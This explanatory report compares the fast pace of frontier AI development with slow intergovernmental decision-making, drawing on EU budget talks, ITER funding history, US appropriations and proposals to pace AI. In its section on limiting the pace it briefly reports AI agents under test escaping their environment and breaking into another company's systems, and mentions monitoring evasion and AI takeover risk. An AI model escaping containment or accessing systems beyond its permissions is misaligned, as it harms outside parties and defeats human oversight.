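# The mismatch between frontier AI development cycles and intergovernmental decision cycles

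## What is being compared: AI development cycles and government decision cycles

Private companies develop the most capable AI models and release new ones every few weeks or months. Governments acting together work through annual budgets, multi-year financial plans and councils that meet a few times a year. On 18 November 2026, for example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Nine days later, the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states ended a special summit without agreeing on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, Xinhua, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed that budget sixteen months earlier,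 in July 2025.

The two events differ in kind. A company can release a model on its own authority, and Neon was a small step, scoring one point above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. The EU leaders, whose governments had opposed interests, were trying to agree on seven years of spending, which the Commission had originally proposed to set at nearly 2 trillion euros. A fair comparison has to match decisions of the same kind, such as one order for computing equipment with another, or one model release with another. Governments that built advanced AI together would face both kinds of decision, and it is an open question which ones they could make in time and through which bodies.

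### Frontier models, training runs and computing clusters

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The term has no single agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in current use: some compare models with one another, some add a test of whether a model could endanger public safety, and some governments set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology advances. If a treaty defines frontier models by their size in the year of signature, the definition will cover ordinary models a few years later, so somebody needs the authority to revise it.

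Developers make such a model by training a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, on examples. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. A training run is the continuous use of a computing cluster to produce a model, and lasts weeks to months. The cluster is a large group of specialized chips, in one data centre or several linked ones, that work on the same task. Developers call computing resources "compute".

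Two intervals describe the pace of private AI development. The release interval is the time between one developer's successive frontier models. The compute lead time runs from the commitment to a data centre or chip order to the day the capacity comes online. The two can differ widely, since a company may release a model every few weeks using clusters it committed to years before. A slow public body that started early might therefore order a data centre in time and still miss every decision that came up during a training run.

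The costs of frontier AI development have been rising fast enough to make delay expensive. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that a leading training run in 2025 cost about $480 million, excluding staff, and that the hardware for a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. Assuming that costs keep growing at their past rates, by a factor of 2.4 a year for runs and 1.9 for clusters, they project $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion for 2028. They caution that the method has significant limitations, and some forecasts they cite are far higher. If the projection is roughly right, a group of governments that agreed on $3 billion in 2025 and spent it in 2028 could buy about a seventh of a leading cluster.

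### What a joint AI project would be

A joint AI project is one that several governments fund and oversee together to develop frontier AI. The idea predates the current proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included building cutting-edge AI systems among the functions that international institutions might perform, but marked it only as a "maybe" for each goal it could serve. The paper also sketched a joint project for AI safety research and named CERN and ITER as similar institutions.

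The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, is affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The blueprint addresses "bridge powers", countries that have many researchers and substantial data and computing capacity but could not sustain frontier development alone. By the authors' figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Countries other than the United States and China can buy foreign systems and become dependent on them, or limit their use and fall behind. The authors argue that a partnership could let countries avoid that choice.

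The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a very different membership in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a research note he describes as work in progress. The United States would be joined by the other four members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). The project would hire one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which MacAskill means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

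How much speed matters depends on the project. The bridge powers would be trying to catch up with American and Chinese developers who had no reason to wait for them. MacAskill's coalition would include the country where the leading developers work and would aim for at least a short monopoly, so it could take longer over some decisions. It would have that extra time only if the ban held and neither China nor another outsider was close behind.

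No government has a direct precedent, so proposals of this kind draw on older joint ventures in science and engineering. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states govern through a council. ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. The International Space Station is an orbiting laboratory that the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built and operate together.

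### The five steps of a decision

A government responds to an event in five steps: it notices the need to act, puts the issue on an agenda, deliberates, obtains money or ratification, and carries out the decision. Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty and often requires a vote in parliament.

Suppose ten governments run a joint AI project with one cluster. In November a private developer releases a model that is much better than expected. The project's engineers spend two months testing it and studying what they can of the method, and conclude in January that their next training run, planned for September, needs a third more chips than the cluster has.

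The director can't place an order of that size without approval from the governing council, the body of member-state representatives that holds final authority. The council meets in June and December, and its rules require papers six weeks ahead. The proposal is on the June agenda, and most delegates are in favour, but two have no instructions from their finance ministries and a third wants to know which country's firms will get the contracts. The council approves the order in December. The members then have to find the money. Some can draw on funds they already hold, while others need a vote on the next national budget, and the last parliament votes in April. The director can sign the order only after that vote, and the compute lead time starts when the order is signed.

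Decision time is the time from recognizing that a decision is needed to having one that is binding and funded. In the example, it lasts fifteen months, from January to April of the following year, and the delegates spend perhaps two afternoons of that in discussion. The total delay also includes the time before the need is recognized and the time taken to carry out the decision, so an organization that decides quickly can still be late if it was slow to recognize the need.

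Whether fifteen months is too long depends on the required response time, which is how long a decision can take before it loses most of its value. The chips were meant for a run in September, so the order went out seven months after the run should have begun. If they had been meant for a new data centre three years away, the same fifteen months might have done little harm.

A private developer goes through the same steps, with a chief executive or a board in place of the council and its own or borrowed money in place of national contributions. The process differs in how many separate bodies must agree and whether the money is already available. No single reform speeds up every step. Better monitoring shortens the first step but not the fourth, and a standing reserve fund does the reverse.

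### How often a body meets and how long it takes to decide

People often judge the speed of an international body by its calendar, which can mislead. Suppose a council meets every *T* months, requires papers *D* months in advance, and needs *n* meetings to settle a matter. If the need can arise at any point in the cycle, the average time from need to approval is

*T*/2 + *D* + (*n* − 1) × *T*.

For a council that meets every six months, with papers due six weeks ahead and two meetings per decision, this gives 3 + 1.5 + 6, or ten and a half months. If the council met every three months and still needed only two meetings, the total would fall to six months. But if delegates need half a year after the first discussion to obtain instructions from their capitals, the quarterly council needs three meetings and takes nine months, only six weeks less than the council that meets every six months.

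The EU's long-term budget is an example. At the start of 2026, the heads of state or government planned to discuss it at four regular meetings that year and possibly at an extraordinary session in November, according to Agence Europe's *António Costa plans extraordinary European summit in late November* (2026). They postponed the discussion at the March meeting, as Agence Europe reported in *European Council postpones discussions on EU's next long-term budget* (2026), and the November session ended without a deal. The leaders had enough occasions to meet, but they disagreed about how much to spend and on what, and an extra summit could do little about that. Even after an agreement, the necessary legislation would take up 2027 and funding would begin in January 2028, according to the timetable Zhu and colleagues describe.

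### The worry about speed, and the case for deliberation

The worry is that a joint AI project would make decisions too slowly to stay near the frontier or respond to danger. Ho and colleagues raised an early version of this concern in 2023, when they warned that rapid progress would make it hard for an international body to set standards that keep up. Abecassis and colleagues extend the concern to AI development itself. They call for an "agile and streamlined governance architecture" that avoids the lengthy consensus processes they believe have hampered some earlier multinational initiatives. In a note on their precedents, which include CERN and ITER, they add that governments would have to adapt these models significantly to move fast enough. Their memo does not measure how slow the earlier projects were or trace the delays to particular steps.

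MacAskill, too, counts bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project. Such a project could be more likely than one run by the United States alone to fall behind competitors, or to make incompetent decisions that end in disaster, including a takeover by AI. But MacAskill's note for Forethought lists a potentially larger lead over competitors among the advantages, because several countries would pool their resources. MacAskill tentatively favours the international project, though without estimating which effect is stronger.

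One response to the worry about slow government decisions is that deliberation is part of what governments would bring. An expert in a survey on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), said that democratic decisions are slow because they require consulting all groups in society. The same expert wanted governments to look for faster methods while keeping safeguards for society. A project that simply copied a company's decision-making would lose this consultation, though the point rests on a single respondent's remark.

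Apart from representation, limited evidence can also be a reason to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait may leave people exposed. Faster procedures let a council act early, but this helps only if the council can tell when early action is wise.

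Member governments have their own interest in being able to object. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a single state faces few internal constraints if it wants to withhold a powerful model from others, whereas members with differing interests would make blanket withholding harder. The objections and consultations that provide this protection also lengthen decision time. They propose combining oversight by member states with operational autonomy for an appointed leadership, which leaves open which decisions each would make.

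MacAskill's proposal deliberately includes some delay. If the technology allows, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founding members. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, and it would fail if one government could complete the procedure quickly on its own. MacAskill also wants the leaders of all founding members to have access to kill switches for the data centres.

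## How fast private developers train, release and build

The pace of private AI development depends on how often developers release models, how long training runs take and how long data centres take to build. Construction is the slowest of the three, taking between one and about four years for a very large data centre.

### Release intervals

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both companies took roughly two to three months between these releases. OpenAI's pace was similar in autumn 2026. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote about the capabilities of a model called Astra in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and by 17 November the programmer Willison (2026) was comparing the new GPT-6.2 Astra with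 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Google's releases come in clusters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro as released on 18 November 2025. Gemini 4 Neon followed exactly a year later, as the last of four models released in seven weeks, on average just over two weeks apart.

Developers can release new models at short intervals without training each one from scratch. They first pretrain a model to predict a huge quantity of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. A company can repeat this second stage on an existing pretrained model and release the result under a new number. Using OpenAI's own figures, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining barely improved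 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training. Its pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Developers also have stronger models than those they have released. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, as the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A government that relied on public releases to judge when it needed to make a decision would not have known about the August model for at least three months.

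### How long training runs last, and why there is a limit

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by computing power used. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 took up to about 90 days.

Developers can't profitably lengthen their runs forever, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline. Chips and algorithms together improve at a rate *g*, and the developer has to settle on both when the run begins. A run of length *L* uses chips and methods that are worse than those at the deadline by a factor of e^(−*gL*), but it uses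 them for a time *L*. Its useful output is therefore proportional to

*L* · e^(−*gL*).

The derivative with respect to *L* is (1 − *gL*) · e^(−*gL*). It is positive when *L* is below 1/*g* and negative when *L* is above it, so output is greatest at *L* = 1/*g*. A run longer than that loses more from its older chips and methods than it gains from the extra time.

Epoch's estimate of the limit has fallen from nearly 15 months to less than nine since 2022:

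| Input | 2022 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.281 (×1.32 a year) | 0.300 (×1.35 a year) |
| Algorithms | 0.541 (×1.72 a year) | 1.099 (×3 a year) |
| Combined rate *g* | 0.822 | 1.399 |
| Limit, 1/*g* | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |

Almost all of the change comes from the figure for algorithms. With the new chip figure alone, the limit would have dropped only to 14.3 months. Sevilla and colleagues called the older figure for algorithms their biggest uncertainty. It came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold over seven years. The new limit is also uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If Epoch's trends continue, the longest training runs would reach it around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

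The formula also implies that developers lose little by choosing somewhat shorter runs. At the later growth rates, a six-month run produces about 94 per cent of the output of an 8.6-month run with the same deadline, and a three-month run produces about two thirds.

The 2022 limit falls to 6.5 months if the developer's budget is also growing, because waiting then brings more money as well as better chips. According to an analysis that Epoch added in May 2026, the limit is 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run but can't change the algorithm. Epoch's later estimate leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that engineers can usually add chips to a run in progress.

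In 2023 a student research project with mentors from Epoch tested the theory against 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit, then 5.4 months, but was consistent with the others. The evidence gave less support to the reasoning behind the limit. The average run used chips that were two and a half years old, and developers who accepted shorter runs did not consistently get better chips in return. Several developers told the students that they gave little thought to waiting for better hardware.

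An Epoch researcher later replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected training runs to last no more than about a year, at least while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating the maximum length of a training run than for predicting how long a particular run will last.

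Some frontier runs may be much shorter than suggested by Epoch's sample, which contains only the models that used the most computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each (机器之心). A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 30 per cent of its peak speed, would need about 39 days for 10²⁶ calculations. A site with 1.4 million such chips would need about three days, if all of them could work on the same run. Either run could start and finish between the meetings of a governing council that met twice a year.

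### What a delay costs

The growth rates in Epoch's formula can also be used to estimate how much delay raises costs. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a developer using six-month-old methods needs √3, or about 1.7, times as much computing power to reach the same result. Epoch's confidence interval for algorithmic progress, a factor of two to six a year, gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Chips improve more slowly, so using six-month-old chips multiplies the cost by only about 1.16. Together, the older methods and chips double the cost. The imaginary project in the previous section took fifteen months to approve and fund a chip order. If it had fixed its chips and methods at the start of that period, it would have needed 5.7 times as much money for the same result as a developer who chose both at the end.

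This penalty depends on what the decision fixes. A project that waits six months for its money and then trains with the latest methods gets more for each dollar than it would have at the start, but its model still arrives six months later, when its rivals have advanced. Governments could therefore avoid part of the penalty by approving a sum and a purpose, then choosing chips and methods once the money is available.

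Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year in 2026. Epoch's index of the best models' capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning around April 2024. The evaluation organization METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If algorithmic progress had also doubled in pace, from threefold to ninefold a year, algorithms would improve threefold during a six-month delay.

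In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. However, OpenAI measured the loss on a small collection of text from its own codebase, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the change of pace is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Loss and capability scores also improve when a developer spends more, so neither can replace the threefold figure, but they do suggest that 1.7 is somewhat low.

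### How developers divide their computing power

The training run that produces a released model uses only a small share of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and 9.6 per cent of that went to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. From the size of the companies' released models, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

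These are estimates for only three companies, with wide margins of error. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one family of models whose training cost is uncertain; without that family, the share would be about 12 per cent. The percentages measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. But the result is similar for companies of very different sizes in two countries.

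The rest of the money pays for small experiments, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before a large run, and models that the company never releases. Researchers make many choices about what to run, and each depends on the results of the last. A council could set the total budget but could hardly approve each experiment, so a joint project would have to leave most of the allocation to its staff.

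A budget that covers only the final training run would be far too small. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in their blueprint for a multinational project that a leading run in 2025 would cost $480 million. If final runs account for 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of spending on research computing, the total would be about $2.1 billion to $5 billion.

Latecomers might need to spend less. They can read publications, pick up rumours, study the leading models' behaviour or train on their outputs, and so skip some of the experiments the leaders paid for. If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. This is true of MiniMax, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A coalition of countries starting behind the frontier should therefore not count on this saving.

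### Building a data centre

Epoch follows the construction of large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. For each site, it records when land clearing or construction visibly starts, when part of the site first shows signs of running, and when the whole site can draw one gigawatt of power, enough to supply around a million American homes. The dates are approximate because, when Epoch has no direct sign that a building is running, it assumes the building started 150 days after its roof was completed, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing.

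Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI expected to build in twelve months. In November 2025 Epoch forecast that the site would reach one gigawatt in February 2026, which implies that construction began around February 2025. It expected Colossus 2 to have as much computing power as 1.4 million H100 chips, compared with 100,000 for the leading data centres of mid-2024. By November 2026 Colossus 2, now owned by SpaceX, was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is consistent with the forecast but does not show when the site passed one gigawatt.

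Epoch forecast that four other sites would reach a gigawatt in 2026: Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic in January, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene in July. Large sites open in stages, and a developer can use the first buildings while work continues on the others. At Abilene, a satellite image from 26 September 2025 showed two buildings that were probably already in full operation, ten months before the site was due to reach a gigawatt. Epoch expected Microsoft's Fairwater to open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027.

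The range of 1 to 3.6 years is probably optimistic for a joint project. Epoch counts from the first visible work on the ground, but compute lead time starts with the commitment to build or buy, and the owner may spend months on land, permits and a grid connection before work begins. The sites are also all in the United States, and a country that issued permits or connected power more slowly would need longer.

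Epoch estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads also draw power, so a site that uses one gigawatt in total supports fewer servers and costs closer to $30 billion. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projected that the hardware for a leading cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, which would pay for about two thirds of a one-gigawatt site at Epoch's prices. The comparison is imperfect because companies also use these sites to serve customers, but it suggests that the projection is low.

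Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven (Epoch AI). If a joint project planned a site to match today's largest and opened it two years later, the site would have about 9 per cent of the record-holder's computing capacity, assuming the trend continued. Six more months of deliberation, with the planned size unchanged, would cut that to about 5 per cent. The project's members could avoid this by planning for the computing capacity they expect the largest site to have on opening day, but they would then have to approve a site with about eleven times the capacity of any that existed when they voted.

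### Contracts for computing power

Private developers also commit themselves years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that Anthropic entered into agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum was committed years ahead. The upper figure averages about $47 billion a month, more than the typical cost of a one-gigawatt site.

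By late November, spending commitments had reached $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Each total was roughly eleven times the company's annual revenue, which Parekh put at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI at current rates. The totals are estimates, and the companies may pay less if some contracts allow it.

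The companies that build the data centres also rely increasingly on outside money. In June 2026 Epoch found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in August it judged, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

A government with a multi-year budget can make commitments about as long as a private developer's contracts. But the developer can sign one contract in March and a larger one in June, as its needs become clearer, without asking several parliaments for the money each time. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed, and that the money already committed will make it harder for any company to slow down.

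### Proposals to limit the pace

In 2026 many people at the leading developers began to argue that the pace was too fast. In July more than 1,200 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

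OpenAI could make that decision alone, and later said that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that pauses falls behind rivals that continue. On 22 November Pachocki therefore proposed that all developers adopt common limits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

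Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If the fragments that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set the minimum perplexity allowed.

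In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin notes that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for violations.

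On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

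Developers could also get around such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. They still think a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

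One of those alternatives restricts how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would log what their chips were doing, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had a powerful incentive to cheat.

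Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. It might also do little to lengthen the time between releases, since companies can repeat reinforcement learning on a model they already have.

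Kaplan replied to Pachocki within twelve days, faster than most governing councils could call a meeting. But more than four months after their employees' July statement, the two companies still had not agreed on a limit. Like governments, they would have to agree on a common measure, a threshold and an inspector before a limit could bind either company.

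## United States annual budgets and the American share of ITER

An American contribution to a joint AI project would need money from Congress, which decides most spending on research and defence one year at a time. In 2006, for example, the United States agreed to provide about 9 per cent of the construction costs of ITER, the international fusion reactor being built in France, and Congress has voted on the payments year by year.

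### The annual cycle

Congress funds federal agencies through appropriations, laws that permit an agency to commit money, usually for a single fiscal year. The fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. An agency starts work on its request about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins. The Office of Management and Budget reviews the request for the White House in the autumn, and the President has until the first Monday in February to send a combined budget to Congress. The fiscal 2027 budget arrived two months late, on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

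The President's budget is only a proposal. Congress divides the money among twelve appropriations bills, and the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass identical versions of each one before the President can sign it. The bill that covers the Department of Energy, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9022* (2026), reached the full House on 22 May. In the Senate, 41 senators can block such a bill, because ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes.

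If an appropriations bill is not law by 1 October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends earlier funding levels and normally bars new activities. Without one, the agencies the bill would fund must suspend most of their work, which is known as a government shutdown.

Congress had finished none of the twelve annual appropriations bills when fiscal 2026 began. A stopgap had passed the House but not the Senate, and much of the government shut down until 12 November 2025. The shutdown is usually counted as 43 days, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) gives 42 because it leaves out the day the President signed the bill. Two more lapses followed in 2026. A partial shutdown lasted from January to 3 February, and the Department of Homeland Security went without funding from 14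 February to 30 April. The Department of Energy got its full-year appropriation on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

Congress acted earlier on the stopgap for fiscal 2027 than it had on the one in 2025. The U.S. House's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) was introduced on 18 July, and President Trump signed the final version on 2 September, a month before the deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* reports that it passed the House by 370 votes to 48. Even with that support, it took 46 days to go from introduction to signature. The bitterly contested stopgap of 2025 took only 11 days longer, but it was introduced just two weeks before the money ran out.

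The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. In late November members of Congress were discussing another, to last until February or 31 March 2027 (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took a procedural step towards combining the new stopgap with the annual defence policy bill, but the parties had still not settled how much to give the military or whether to restrict spending on the war with Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). If the new stopgap runs to 31 March, half of fiscal 2027 could pass before agencies have full-year budgets. A joint AI project could lose months to such a dispute even if nobody in Congress opposed the project.

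### Why an international pledge does not bind a later Congress

Under Article I of the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only after Congress has appropriated it by law. An international agreement is not an appropriation, whether the Senate consents to it as a treaty or both chambers approve it by ordinary legislation. The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, so American negotiators usually promise funds "subject to appropriations".

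The other six members joined ITER by treaty, while the United States used a congressional-executive agreement, which rests on legislation passed by both chambers. The agreement is binding, and a country that withdraws still owes its share of the construction costs (Ambrose 2016, *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER*). The Department of Energy estimated in 2016 that leaving could cost more than $2 billion. However, the other members cannot make Congress appropriate the money.

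The ITER Agreement took effect on 24 October 2007. That December, Congress cut the planned American payment for fiscal 2008 from $160 million to the equivalent of $37 million in 2023 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

The annual vote gives legislators regular chances to stop paying for a project that is going wrong. When Congress authorized American participation in 2005, it also barred the United States from paying for cost overruns on components made by other members. A government that paid its whole contribution at the start would have less influence over how the project spent it.

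### What the fiscal 2027 stopgap permits

The text in the Congressional Record (2026) funds activities that agencies carried out in fiscal 2026, at the fiscal 2026 rate. Under section 104, agencies cannot use the money to begin or restart a project that had no funding or legal authority in that year, which budget officials call a new start. The Department of Defense also cannot raise production rates above those of fiscal 2026 or begin certain multiyear purchases. Under section 110, all agencies may take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. These limits keep Congress free to choose the full-year amounts later.

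A first American payment to a joint AI project would be a new start, so it would have to wait for a full-year law or a special exception. A larger payment to a cluster that the United States already supported would probably not be a new start, but the agency could spend only at the previous year's rate.

Congress provided $170.7 million for ITER in fiscal 2026. At that rate, the 72-day stopgap provides about $34 million. The Department of Energy has reason to spend even that slowly, because the President has requested only $77.5 million for all of fiscal 2027.

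New AI programmes go through the same annual budget process. The fiscal 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy, which would oversee the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine supercomputers, AI systems and scientific data in one research platform. The House bill did not fund the office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Eight months after the request, Congress had not passed any version of the bill.

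### What happened to the American share of ITER

The first estimate of the American contribution was $1.1 billion. Eight years after the agreement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Fusion Energy* (2014) that the estimate had risen by almost $3 billion and the expected completion date had slipped by 20 years. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a range of $1.45 billion to $2.2 billion in January 2008 and $4 billion to $6.5 billion after a review that Congress requested in 2013. The current estimate, from December 2023, is $6.5 billion, with completion in the last three months of 2039.

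For most of this time the department had no baseline, meaning no fixed cost and date against which Congress could measure progress. GAO found that the department could not set one because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule. ITER's council approved a new schedule in June 2016, and seven months later the department set a baseline for the first phase of American work. The rest of the work had no baseline until December 2023, seventeen years after the agreement.

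The rising cost turned some senators against the project. The Senate Appropriations Committee called for withdrawal several years in a row, including 2017. Lamar Alexander, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Department of Energy, argued that ITER would take money from work he considered more important, such as faster supercomputers. The House wanted to stay in the project and prevailed each time.

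For fiscal 2017 the United States provided $50 million for ITER instead of $105 million, a cut that AFP's *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017) attributes to a smaller Energy Department budget. The American project office laid off 17 subcontractors, leaving 55 employees and 42 subcontractors on site. The United States also sent ITER no cash for fiscal 2016 or 2017 and owed $65 million for the two years, according to *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (American Institute of Physics, 2018). For fiscal 2018 the administration requested $63 million, although the Energy Department had earlier estimated that it would need $275 million.

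Congress restored much of the money in March 2018, almost six months into the fiscal year. In 2023 prices, American funding for ITER fell from $147 million in fiscal 2016 to $62 million in 2017, then rose to $146 million in 2018 and $280 million by 2020. The 2018 amount was roughly $120 million at the time, nearly twice what the administration had requested but less than half of what the department estimated was needed.

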